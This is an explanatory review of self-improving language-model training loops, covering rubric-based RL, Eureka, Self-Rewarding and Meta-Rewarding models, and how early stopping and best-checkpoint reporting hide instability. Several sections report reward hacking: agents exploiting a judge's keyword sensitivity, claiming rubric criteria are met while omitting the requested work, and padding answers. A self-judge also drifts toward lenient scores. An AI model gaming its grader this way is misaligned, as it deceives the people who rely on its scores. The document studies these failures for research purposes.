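# How early stopping and selective reporting affect the apparent stability of self-improving AI training

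## What an agent-judge loop is and where people intervene in it

An agent-judge loop is a method of training a language model on grades from another language model or from itself. The model being trained is the agent, which many papers call the policy. The model that grades it is the judge, and the grades serve as the agent's reward. The judge can be a fixed outside model, a model that researchers update during the project, or the agent itself, as in the 2024 experiment Self-Rewarding Language Models. Researchers use these loops for tasks without an answer key, such as medical advice, where human graders would be slow and expensive.

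Published loops of this kind often look stable because the agent's scores climb and the released model is better than the one training started from. But people watch the loop, decide when to stop it, pick the version to release, adjust the settings between attempts, and choose which attempts to write up. The same loop might behave differently without them.

### One round of training

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, describe a typical case. Their agent was Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and its task was to answer medical questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. For every question the agent wrote 16 answers, and the judge marked each criterion as met or unmet. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met:

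$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge says the answer meets it and 0 if not.

As a small example, suppose a parent asks what to do about a toddler's high fever, and the rubric has three criteria: the answer lists the signs that call for urgent care (weight 5), gives the medicine dose by body weight (weight 3), and uses clear language (weight 2). The agent writes four answers. According to the judge, one meets all three criteria, one omits the dose, one omits the urgent signs, and one meets only the clarity criterion. Their rewards are 1.0, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.6. The training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), subtracts that average, which leaves +0.4, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.4. It then divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which only rescales the numbers, and changes the agent's parameters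 so that answers with positive numbers become more likely and those with negative numbers less likely.

That parameter change is one step, and the full pass of generating, judging and training is one round. In a setup like this, a round may contain a single step, and papers count steps. Other loops generate and judge a large batch of answers, then take many steps on it. Papers on those loops count rounds, often called "iterations".

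Three more terms describe how people handle a run. A checkpoint is a copy of the agent saved at some point in training. A hyperparameter is a setting that people choose before or between runs, such as the number of answers per question or the learning rate, which scales each parameter change. A seed is the number that fixes a run's randomness; runs that differ only in seed can end differently. For example, the main results in *PRISM* (2026) come from a "validation-selected seed-42 checkpoint after 19,000 training steps". The project uses judge rewards to train a model to recover another model's instructions from that model's internal activations.

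Many loops also penalize the agent for drifting from a reference model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) gives the general objective as the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the agent's answers have moved from the reference model's. The penalty strength $\beta$ is another hyperparameter.

### Why a rising judge score is not enough

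Ground truth means correct answers or true task scores that do not depend on the judge. In the fever example, it would include whether the dose is right, which nothing in the round above checks. If the top answer gives a wrong dose in a confident tone and the judge passes it, the step makes wrong doses more likely.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put the problem in one equation:

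$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

The judge's score $J$ is the sum of the answer's true quality $r_{\text{true}}$, a term $B$ for everything the judge rewards that is unrelated to quality, and noise. Training pushes up $J$, but the rise can come from $r_{\text{true}}$ or from $B$, and you can't tell which from $J$ alone. Reward hacking is when the agent raises $J$ without doing the task better, meaning that on average $B$ grows while $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls.

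Agents find $B$ without any hint. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports an optimizer that discovered a judge's sensitivity to certain keywords, although nothing in its history pointed to it. Mimicking the wording was an easier way to score than being precise. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the model increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric while leaving out the derivation or explanation that the question asked for, and the judge could still give those answers high scores. By step 600, all eight answers to 41.2% of the questions received full marks, so the rubric score could no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones on those questions.

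Detecting the problem requires a measure from outside the loop. In the medical run, Yang and colleagues had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to a separate set of questions every 20 steps. Both judges' scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score on the same answers kept rising to 72%. In a parallel run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. That is closer to a collapse, which is a large and lasting fall in true performance during training, often while the judge's reward keeps rising.

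A stronger judge can also be wrong. *Rubric Dropout* argues that a constant bias would shift the stronger judge's whole curve up or down, but could not make it fall while the training judge's curve rises. Errors that change along with the agent's style could produce that pattern, so the team also examined which criteria the training judge credited wrongly and how the agent's answers had changed. They found template-like shortcuts, which makes real decline the better explanation but doesn't prove it.

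Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found much the same using a panel of three strong judges as the outside measure. When the training judge was weak, its score peaked at or near the last checkpoint, although the panel's score had peaked mid-run. Anyone watching only the reward would have seen no reason to stop. With a better training judge, the two scores stayed close throughout. Even so, when strong judges compared medical answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of questions, because the rubric rewarded completeness and barely covered errors or padding. Each setting had one seed, so some of the detail may be luck. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar split in clinical consultation, where the agent improved on the usual published score and the damage appeared only on criteria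 held out from training.

When a researcher stops a run also affects whether it looks stable. Wang and Hao's group planted known biases in a judge, one per run, across eight settings. Hacking took hold in six of them, between steps 68 and 478, and did not appear in the other two. A researcher who stopped the slowest of those six runs at step 400 could have published a curve with no sign of hacking.

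The pattern predates language-model judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained agents against learned reward models and used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human opinion. As the training reward kept climbing, the gold score rose and then fell. It followed $d(a - b\log d)$, which peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted to gold scores, so finding the peak requires gold scores from this run or earlier ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the finding to methods that train no separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) showed mathematically that the amount of drift a reward model can support should grow only with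 the logarithm of the number of comparisons it was trained on.

### Where people intervene

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a process that runs without ongoing human annotation or manual correction. Even when a loop does all its own grading and training, researchers may still decide when to stop it and what to do with its output. The survey also describes evaluation as a bottleneck, because it remains slow and costly even though the improvement can run autonomously. Most human interventions depend on that evaluation.

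The most direct intervention is to watch a run and stop it. Researchers track a score that the agent is not training on, read samples of its answers, and end the run when either looks bad. Early stopping means ending a run, or keeping an earlier checkpoint, because a measurement indicates that later training makes the model worse. That measurement can come from labelled questions, a stronger judge or a human reader. An unattended system has only the training judge's score and signals computed from the agent itself, which may be useful. Mahmoud's group built a signal from the agent's own probabilities, comparing how likely its answers are with and without the rubric in view, and in every run the signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. They could confirm this only because they had the panel. Someone could also give the system labelled questions in advance, but then a person has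 supplied the ground truth. A human reader is still needed to notice faults that nobody thought to measure.

Choosing a checkpoint is different because it happens with the whole run in view. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) gives a clean example. The team saved the model every 25 iterations up to 125, compared the versions on a development set, settled on number 100, and only then ran the final test. This is careful work. It also uses scores from iteration 125 to decide in favour of iteration 100, and a running system has no scores from its own future. *RecurSE* (2026), on training models to grade with rubrics, expresses the limit as an inequality. If $O$ is the best score anywhere in the run and $\hat{t}$ is the checkpoint that a rule picks from live signals, then

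$$O - \text{Score}(\hat{t}) \ge 0$$

Best-checkpoint reporting, or publishing the highest score reached during a run instead of the score at a point fixed in advance, always makes this difference zero. How much better this makes a method look depends on how much its scores vary during the run.

Some teams select a checkpoint by the training judge's own score on held-out questions, as in *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), and an unattended system could do the same. Held-out questions will show whether an agent has memorized its training questions, but they are a poor test of whether it has fooled the judge, because the same judge has the same weaknesses on both sets. *Rubric-Grounded RL* leaves open how reliable its judge is, because it doesn't compare the judge with humans or other judges.

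People sometimes intervene even when the selection rule was written beforehand. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model, not an agent-judge loop. Its developers fixed their selection rule before the pilot runs, but no checkpoint qualified. They waived one failed test item, and the first author later chose the release version. Under the original rule, without the waiver, there would have been no release.

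Tuning draws on information from other runs, including bad ones. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, describes this in unusual detail. The models' reinforcement learning combines rewards from automatic checkers and a language-model judge. Before the final run, the team trained on one data set at a time and watched the first 500 to 1,000 steps. When they trained only on instruction-following tasks, higher instruction-following scores came with lower general chat scores. The final mixture, which included chat questions with judge rewards, avoided this trade-off. A reader who saw only the final run would not learn that a similar recipe had this fault. An unattended run has no other runs to be compared with, and a system that launched its own comparison runs would still need a trustworthy score to rank them. Gao and colleagues found that one tuned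 setting, the drift penalty, affected the gold score much as early stopping would, though they warned that the result might be sensitive to other hyperparameters.

A researcher needs to know only that a run went wrong to leave it unpublished and write about a different one, often for ordinary reasons such as a suspected bug. Readers then cannot tell how many attempts preceded a success. The remedy is to report every run, as *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) does for its main sweep over three models, two data sets, three learning rates and two seeds. It includes all 36 runs instead of only those at the best learning rate. Unattended training offers no way to set a failed run aside, so if the run fails, the owner is left with the failed agent.

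### Two claims behind one result

People may cite a successful run as evidence that a method can produce a good model when competent people run it. They may also cite the same run as evidence that the process stays stable in unattended training, where no person monitors, stops or retunes runs, or selects among them.

Early stopping is sound practice when the claim is about the method. If the agent is better at step 240 than at step 600, it makes sense to release the step 240 version, and reporting its score on fresh test questions gives readers true and useful information. But stopping there removes the evidence for a claim about unattended training, because the run contains no data on what the agent would have become by step 600.

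Which scores are reported can also change which method looks worth using. *Rubric Dropout* is named after a remedy that hides a random part of the rubric from the reward at each step. On science questions, hiding about half the criteria raised the peak score only slightly, from 67.5 to 69.8, but it raised the average over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4 to 57.4. Comparing only the peaks would leave out most of this benefit. It would also leave out that the agent with the remedy still lost more than 16 points after its best checkpoint.

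Not every training run that stops early would have declined if it had continued. The Olmo team released its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued the run to 2,300. Most scores held steady or rose, including a 20-point gain on one instruction-following benchmark, while a chat benchmark fell by five points. The team ended the longer run because it ran out of computing power, while performance was still improving. Automatic checkers supplied much of the reward, so this was an easier case than a loop that depends on a judge alone. Still, the 750-step result alone could not have shown whether performance would improve or decline with more training.

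## Eureka: true task scores choose the reward, the run and the checkpoint

A robot that learns by reinforcement needs a reward function, which is code that scores its behaviour from moment to moment. Writing one by hand takes a lot of trial and error. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 instead. GPT-4 wrote reward code for simulated robots, read a summary of the resulting training, and rewrote the code. Researchers still use the method as a baseline, though GPT-4 is long out of date. *RF-Agent* (2026), which searches a tree of possible rewards, includes a version of Eureka. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) includes one that replaces GPT-4 with the much newer GPT-6 Astra.

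In Eureka, the agent is a neural network that controls the robot, and the judge is the code that GPT-4 wrote. Unlike the medical loop described earlier, this one has ground truth at every stage. Each task has a fitness function, $F$, that measures, for example, whether a cabinet door is open or how far a humanoid has run. The agents train on GPT-4's code rather than on $F$, but Eureka uses $F$ to choose the reward, the search whose result counts, and the checkpoint whose score is published.

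### The search

GPT-4 starts from a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the robot can observe. One round goes as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions. Some crash, but on every task at least one of the first 16 worked.
2. The program trains one agent on each working candidate with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.
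3. It scores each agent with $F$ and keeps the candidate whose agent scored highest.
4. It sends that candidate back to GPT-4 with a log of the training, and GPT-4 writes 16 revisions.

A search lasts five rounds and returns the best reward from any of them. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidates per round, and the team ran five independent searches per task, so each task had 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 candidates.

The log lists the value of each part of the reward, and of $F$, at about ten points during training, plus the maximum, mean and minimum. In one example, a robot hand had to turn an object to a target orientation, and $F$ counted successes in a row. $F$ rose from 0 to 8.83 over the listed points, with a maximum of 9.29. GPT-4 then added a penalty for fast rotation, and the next candidate scored 10.43. The extra detail in the log seems to matter, because normalized scores on nine tasks fell by 28.6% on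 average when the team cut the log down to $F$ alone.

The first candidate's score in that example was 9.29, which is the maximum and not the last value. In a humanoid example, the score was 3.79 and the last listed value was 3.67. The gaps are small because both agents were still near their best when training ended. But under this rule, a reward whose agent succeeded briefly and then failed could win a round, and GPT-4 would base its next 16 candidates on it. The log would show the fall, so GPT-4 might correct it. However, the prompt's advice covers success rates near zero, parts of the reward that never change, and parts that are much larger than the others, but not declines.

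The selection also affects how progress looks. Ma and colleagues showed Eureka's improvement over time by plotting the performance of the best reward found so far. The search replaces that reward only when a new one scores higher, so a round of 16 bad candidates would leave the curve flat. Iterating did help, since two rounds of 16 candidates beat a single round of 32, but the curve doesn't show how often GPT-4's revisions made a reward worse.

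That leaves five searches and one published result for each task. According to the appendix, the team used the maximum over the five searches in every experiment except the test of the shortened log, where they used the average because it was more informative about GPT-4's behaviour. They don't say whether they ranked the searches by scores from the search itself or by the later test scores. If they used the test scores both to pick the best search and to report its result, that would push the result up.

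### The reporting rule

After the search, Ma and colleagues trained five new agents on the final reward. They sampled 10 checkpoints at fixed intervals from each training run, took the highest task score in each run, and averaged the five:

$$\text{reported score} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\;\max_{1 \le j \le 10} F(\pi_{i,j})$$

Here $\pi_{i,j}$ is the agent at checkpoint $j$ of run $i$. During the search, each candidate reward got only one training run, so a mediocre one could win by luck. The five new runs guard against this, because the same luck may not recur when the reward is retrained.

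Retraining does nothing about agents that get worse, however. Suppose two agents learn to pass a cup from one robot hand to the other, and their success rates at the 10 checkpoints are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Agent B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

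Agent A learns the task and keeps doing it, while agent B learns it equally well and then drops the cup every time. The rule gives both 0.8, even though their final scores are 0.8 and 0.0 and their averages over the last three checkpoints are 0.8 and 0.1. Averaging over five runs doesn't separate them, because the rule takes each run's maximum before averaging, so five agents like B would also average 0.8.

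The appendix contains a real run with roughly this shape. Two robot hands were trained on a human-written reward to pass an object from one palm to the other. The logged success rate stayed at zero for a while, rose to 0.25, and ended at 0.03, so the final agent almost always failed. The maximum, reached between the listed points, was 0.33, which is also the success rate for this reward in the example's heading. This is one run on a hard task, so the fall may be partly noise. The heading may also draw on other runs, since the heading and the logged maximum differ in a second example, with a kettle.

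How often this happened to Eureka's own rewards is unknown, because the appendix has no final-checkpoint scores for individual tasks. The closest evidence is a graph of training curves averaged over the 20 two-handed tasks, and an average can keep rising while some of the runs collapse.

### Is the comparison fair?

Ma and colleagues have a good defence of their rule. They applied it to every method, with the same number of checkpoints each time. If it inflates all the scores by a similar amount, the ranking of the methods holds, even though the scores are too high to read as end-of-training results. They also used PPO settings that earlier researchers had tuned for the human-written rewards, which puts Eureka at a disadvantage. A robotics team with a simulator and a fitness function can save and use the best checkpoint, so the peak score is the relevant one for that team.

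The inflation may be unequal, because taking a maximum raises a fluctuating score more than a steady one. The averaged training curves were less smooth under Eureka's rewards than under the human ones, which the team suspected was due to the PPO settings. Whatever the cause, the rule probably favours Eureka a little, and final scores would have shown by how much.

Eureka also had 400 attempts per task, compared with one human-written reward. The comparison is less uneven than those numbers suggest, because people had already selected among their own attempts. The human-written reward for a block-pushing task still contains disabled lines of code, which the Eureka paper interprets as traces of trial and error.

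Eureka reports that its rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. The detailed results show that its rewards matched or beat the human ones on all nine tasks in one benchmark and on 15 of 20 in the other. Those 24 tasks are 83% of the 29, so the paper seems to count ties as wins. To calculate the 52%, the researchers capped each task's score at three times the human level because a few tasks had extreme values. On the cabinet task, one reward's gain over training directly on $F$ was about 12 times the human reward's gain.

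Eureka's results are good evidence that GPT-4 could write a reward under which an agent did the task well at some point in training, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the agent kept doing it well. They also reveal little about how a typical search would end without a selector, since nearly all of them come from the best of five searches.

Researchers had argued about this kind of rule well before Eureka. When DeepMind introduced DQN, its Atari-playing agent, in 2015, it reported the best version found during training, and many papers copied the practice. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, objected that this hides instability. In the game Centipede, one algorithm reached a high score early and then lost it, while DQN peaked much lower but held up better. They proposed reporting the average of the last episodes of training,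 and used the last 100 in their own benchmark. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, later showed that mixing the two rules can reverse a ranking. A method called CURL had appeared to beat one called DER, but CURL's score came from a rule that used a maximum. When DER was scored by that rule too, its result was far above CURL's published one. Eureka avoids this mistake by using one rule throughout.

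### When people or models replace the true score

Eureka needs a fitness function $F$, which Ma and colleagues list as a limitation because nobody has a formula for "running in a stable gait". In a side experiment, a person watched the humanoid and typed comments instead. The first agent moved in forward squat jumps, the second waddled like a duck with its torso near the ground, and the third hopped on one foot. For the humanoid, $F$ measures only forward progress, so it doesn't penalize these faults. Most of 20 outside users preferred the final agent from this process to the one selected using $F$, although the agent trained with comments ran slightly slower.

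In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) used human judgment to select rewards throughout the search. They argued that anyone who could write a good fitness function could also write a good reward. GPT-4 again wrote the reward code, and volunteers watched pairs of 30- to 40-second videos and picked the better behaviour. An Elo system, the kind used to rank chess players, turned their choices into scores. Each generation had 16 new rewards and ten evaluators, who judged 20 pairs each.

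REvolve ends its search after a set number of generations, seven in the experiments, or earlier if people rate an agent at the level of a human driver. It then returns the agent with the highest human rating from any generation. Within a single training run, REvolve is stricter than Eureka, because the agent trains until convergence before anyone rates it, and an agent whose performance had collapsed by then would look bad on video. Across generations, REvolve is just as selective as Eureka. A new reward joins its group only if it scores at least the group's average, which guarantees that the average never falls.

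With fresh evaluators, REvolve's best driving agent scored 1575, just under the human driver's 1586. A version of Eureka that also used human feedback scored 1499. The team could run only two seeds, so the gaps between methods are uncertain. The scores are also relative to the other agents in the comparison, so they poorly measure whether an agent is getting worse in absolute terms.

Later systems have tried to search for rewards without true scores. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) assumes that the search for a racing game's reward has no access to $F$, because success may be too vague to define or too resource-intensive to measure. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), the system writes its own performance metrics from a description of the task. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian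 and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 looks at recordings of each agent, rates how far the agent completed each part of the task, and keeps the reward with the highest average rating.

Lee and colleagues replaced $F$ with a model's opinion because the true score can be wrong too. When they asked a humanoid to push a package gently to a target, the one trained with Eureka's reward threw it there, and the benchmark counted this as a success. Using a model's opinion fixes that problem but removes ground truth from the selection. They also used another language model, GPT-4.1, to measure how well the agents followed instructions, so that part of their evidence rests on a model's opinion as well. They did report the benchmarks' success rates too.

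*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares six of these methods under equal training budgets. Lee's method, the only one without access to true scores, was less consistent on two harder benchmarks, where success is difficult to judge from images. The true scores were also flawed. Of 67 agents trained to walk or crawl, nine earned over 75% of the benchmark's reward, but two human raters found all nine unnatural. Another robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

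The team then built its own method, which runs without access to true scores. It ranked second overall, behind only a variant that uses them. This is encouraging for unattended training. However, although the search itself uses neither people nor true scores, the team chose its settings by trying 24 configurations and comparing their true scores on four tasks.

Of 30 design choices the team tested, only four clearly helped. One was to keep the checkpoint where the agent's own training reward peaked. This rule needs no ground truth, and it should work when the training reward and true performance fall together, as when an agent loses a skill it had. But it fails when the agent has learned to fool the judge, and in the medical run described earlier it would have kept a checkpoint from well into the decline.

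## Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding Language Models: outside checks and settings changed between rounds

Eureka could rank its candidates because every robot task came with a true score. Most requests to a chatbot have no such score. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) at Meta and New York University had a single model write answers, grade them, and learn from the grades. Each round of training therefore also changed how the model graded. The team hoped that as the model got better at answering, it would also get better at grading, which would then improve the next round of answers.

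### The Self-Rewarding loop

The agent was Llama 2 70B, an open Meta model with 70 billion parameters. Before self-rewarding began, the team trained it on two sets of examples built from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations. One set had 3,200 questions with good answers. The other had 1,630 examples of grading, each with a question, an answer, a short justification and a score out of 5. The team called the resulting model M1.

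A self-rewarded round then goes as follows:

1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts. It stays the same throughout.
2. The agent writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The agent grades each answer three times, and the program averages the scores. The grading instructions give one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. The program pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. If they tie, it drops the pair.
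5. The program trains the agent on the pairs, and the trained agent starts the next round.

Suppose the prompt is a question about how to get red wine out of a carpet, and the four answers have average scores of 4.3, 3.7, 3.7 and 2.0. The answers scoring 4.3 and 2.0 become a training pair, and the other two go unused.

The training method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Older methods train a reward model on pairs of answers and then run reinforcement learning against it. DPO skips the reward model and adjusts the agent directly, by minimizing

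$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad d(y) = \ln p(y) - \ln p_0(y)$$

averaged over all the pairs. Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer to a prompt and $y_l$ the rejected one. $p(y)$ is the probability that the agent writes answer $y$ to that prompt, and $p_0(y)$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, usually the agent as it stood when the round began. So $d(y)$ measures how much more likely training has made the answer. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is again the strength of the drift penalty. At the start $d$ is 0 for every answer and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$, the team's setting, the number inside $\sigma$ rises to 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63.

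The formula uses only the order of the two answers. A pair that scored 4.9 and 4.8 counts as much as a pair that scored 5 and 1, which matters once most answers score near the top. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, did not settle how over-optimization would appear in it. The later work on direct alignment algorithms mentioned earlier found the familiar rise and fall in quality.

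Yuan and colleagues tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. M1 won 9.94% of the comparisons, M2 won 15.38% and M3 won 20.44%. M1 had learned only from the seed data, so the self-rewarded rounds were the two that produced M2 and M3, and the benchmark's evidence for a stable loop is two gains in a row.

Two other measures also improved in later rounds. The model's grades matched human rankings on 78.7% of pairs at M1 and 81.7% at M3. In the researchers' own blind comparison of answers to 50 instructions, the later models beat the baseline by wider margins.

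Average answer length grew from 1,092 characters to 1,552 and then 2,552. Language-model judges tend to favour long answers, so part of the rising win rate may reflect length. The team also ran nine standard benchmarks with answer keys, and scores on seven of them fell in both self-rewarded rounds. The grade-school maths score fell from 60.27% to 57.70%, and the score on an easy science test fell from 78.14% to 72.35%. Yuan and colleagues described most of the benchmark scores as roughly maintained and had expected some loss, because the training prompts had little to do with such tests. Losses of this size are not a collapse, but they could have either levelled off or continued in another round.

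### What lay outside the loop

Claude 2, a model from another company, Anthropic, helped decide when each round ended. Every 200 steps, the team saved a checkpoint, had it answer 253 validation prompts, and asked Claude 2 to compare the answers with the previous checkpoint's. With 16 pairs per step, one pass through the data took about 250 steps in the first self-rewarded round and 430 in the second, so this check could have ended a round before training had used all the pairs. The training details don't give the step at which either round stopped, so Claude 2 may have prevented a decline or may have approved every checkpoint.

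A program could do this kind of early stopping without a person by sending the answers to Claude 2 and using its judgments to decide when to stop. Training the agent changes how the agent grades, but it would not change Claude 2. However, the loop would then include an independent judge, so we could infer little from its stability about a model that relies only on its own grades. Claude 2 could also share the agent's bias toward long answers.

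People also supplied the judge's initial skill. To build the 1,630 grading examples, the team had a model grade answers that humans had already ranked, and kept the gradings whose order agreed with the humans. Without this data, the agent often failed to produce a usable score, and the scores it did give typically drifted to 4. With so many ties, the two rounds produced only 541 and 429 training pairs, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 in the main experiment. The agent still improved, but it fell further behind the main version in each round.

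The team even chose the wording of the grading instructions by comparing the model's judgments with human rankings. A model trained only on question-and-answer examples agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs when it used the chosen instructions. It agreed on 26.6% when it used instructions from earlier work, much worse than guessing, because it often failed to rank one answer above the other.

The fixed prompt writer avoided another possible problem. In a small side test, M1, M2 and M3 could all write new prompts, but M2 and M3 tended to write a few and then start answering them. A little clean-up code would probably fix this once someone noticed it.

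Finally, the researchers ended the series, and they were open about its limits. They called the results preliminary, wrote that they "only ran three iterations in a single setting", and left the question of whether reward hacking can happen in the loop to later work. They also expected the improvement to saturate in realistic settings. Their paper supports the claim that a model can improve using its own grades for two rounds, but makes no claim about much later rounds.

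### Meta-Rewarding: a different recipe in each round

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from a team at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, addresses a gap in the original loop, whose training pairs teach the model to answer but not to judge. The team argued that if judging doesn't improve, the gains may level off or turn into reward hacking. They therefore added a third role, in which the model judges its own judgments.

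The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, first trained on the grading examples from the earlier project. In each round, it wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and graded every answer 11 times. For each prompt, the program picked the answer whose grades varied most. The model then compared its gradings of that answer two at a time and chose the one it judged more accurate. It saw each pair in both orders, to limit any preference for the grading shown first. The program converted the wins into Elo ratings and paired the highest-rated grading with the lowest. It then used DPO to train the model on these pairs along with the usual pairs of answers.

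The team also had to stop answers from growing longer. Their setting $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets how close to the best score an answer must be to count as equally good. The program chooses the shortest of these answers. It applies the same margin to the lowest scores and rejects the longest answer there. If the scores for one prompt run from 3.8 to 4.8 and $\rho$ is 0.4, any answer scoring at least 4.4 can be chosen and any answer scoring at most 4.2 can be rejected. With $\rho = 0$, the program selects by score alone.

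The training appendix lists what the team did in each round. They trained for 10 epochs every time, an epoch being one pass through the round's pairs, and then kept an earlier checkpoint:

| Round | Training pairs | Checkpoint kept | $\rho$ | Limit on chosen answers | Limit on chosen judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers and judgments | Epoch 6 | 0 | 2,500 characters | 1,100 |
| 2 | Answers and judgments | Epoch 4 | 0.32 | None listed | 1,000 |
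| 3 | Answers only | Epoch 2 | 0.32 | None listed | No judge training |
| 4 | Answers only | Epoch 2 | 0.4 | None listed | No judge training |

No two rounds used the same training settings. Keeping the round 1 settings would have meant training three times as long in rounds 3 and 4 as the team did, with no length control beyond the character limit. The appendix doesn't say how the team chose the number of epochs. In round 4, the team tried four values of the length-control parameter $\rho$, and average answer length fell from 2,212 characters at $\rho = 0$ to 2,003 at $\rho = 0.4$. The paper gives win rates only for 0.4, so the team may have chosen that value by answer length and not by benchmark score.

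With these adjustments the loop looks very stable. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, which corrects statistically for the advantage of long answers, rose from 25.47% before the first round to 27.85%, 32.66%, 35.45% and 39.44%, while answers stayed near 2,000 characters. An ordinary Self-Rewarding loop with the same kind of length control reached 35.49%. The comparison seems fair because the team tuned that baseline similarly, keeping the checkpoints from epochs 5, 1, 2 and 2 and raising $\rho$ to 0.1 in the last round.

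It's harder to say how much the adjustments contributed. The best evidence comes from round 4 of the baseline. With $\rho$ at 0, its length-controlled rate would have fallen from 34.87% to 34.68%; with $\rho$ at 0.1, it rose to 35.49%. The setting determined whether the rate rose or fell, but the two results differ by only 0.81 points. The paper has no such test for the choice of epochs, where the effect could be larger.

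#### The judge drifted

When the model compared two of its own gradings, it chose the one with the higher score 63.04% of the time in round 1 and 97.68% of the time in round 2. By then it was picking the more generous grading almost regardless of which was more accurate. Its bias toward whichever grading came first also grew, from 43.92% to 68.11% on the paper's measure.

Training on those choices made the judge more lenient, raising its mean score from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5 over the two rounds of judge training. The team measured this on answers written by the original Llama model, so better answers cannot explain the increase. With scores this close to the maximum, the judge also had little room left to mark an improvement.

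Despite the drift, the judge still worked at first. It began to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, against its instructions to use whole numbers, which let it separate good answers more finely. Its agreement with GPT-4 on pairs it had picked itself was higher after round 4 than before round 1. Its agreement with human rankings, however, fell from 63.20% before training to 57.73% after round 1, rose to 66.64% after round 2, and was back down to 62.96% after round 4. The team attributes the late decline to the growing difference between the model's own answers and the human-written ones in the test.

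"Meta-Rewarding Language Models" trained the judge only in rounds 1 and 2. The paper doesn't directly explain why judge training stopped, but its limitations section reports that bias toward the first position "hindered further improvements" in round 3 and that rising scores sped up saturation. It includes no results from a run that trained the judge in all four rounds. An unattended system would naturally run that way, because it would have no reason of its own to turn off judge training, the feature that defines the method.

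The abstract concludes that the results strongly suggest the potential for self-improving models "without human supervision". This is accurate about labels, since no person graded an answer after the initial grading examples, but it describes the process poorly. People chose which epoch to keep four times, raised $\rho$ twice, changed the length limits, and dropped judge training halfway through. The team documented these choices unusually well, which is how we know about them.

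Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, proposed a variant of self-rewarding training that uses only response pairs on which two ways of reading the model's preferences agree. They turned on a length penalty in the second round for one model and in the third round for another.

### What happened in longer runs

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, kept their settings fixed from round to round and ran one more round than their main results show. Their method, DICE, grades each answer using the quantity $\beta\,d(y)$ from the DPO loss, which can be computed for any answer from a DPO-trained model, instead of asking the model for a score. An answer gets a high grade if the latest training made it more likely. DICE subtracts a penalty for length, pairs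 the best answer with the worst, and runs DPO again, mixing in some of the preference data from the model's original training. For comparison, the team ran a baseline they call LLM-as-a-Judge, a loop close to Self-Rewarding in which the model scores its answers out of 5.
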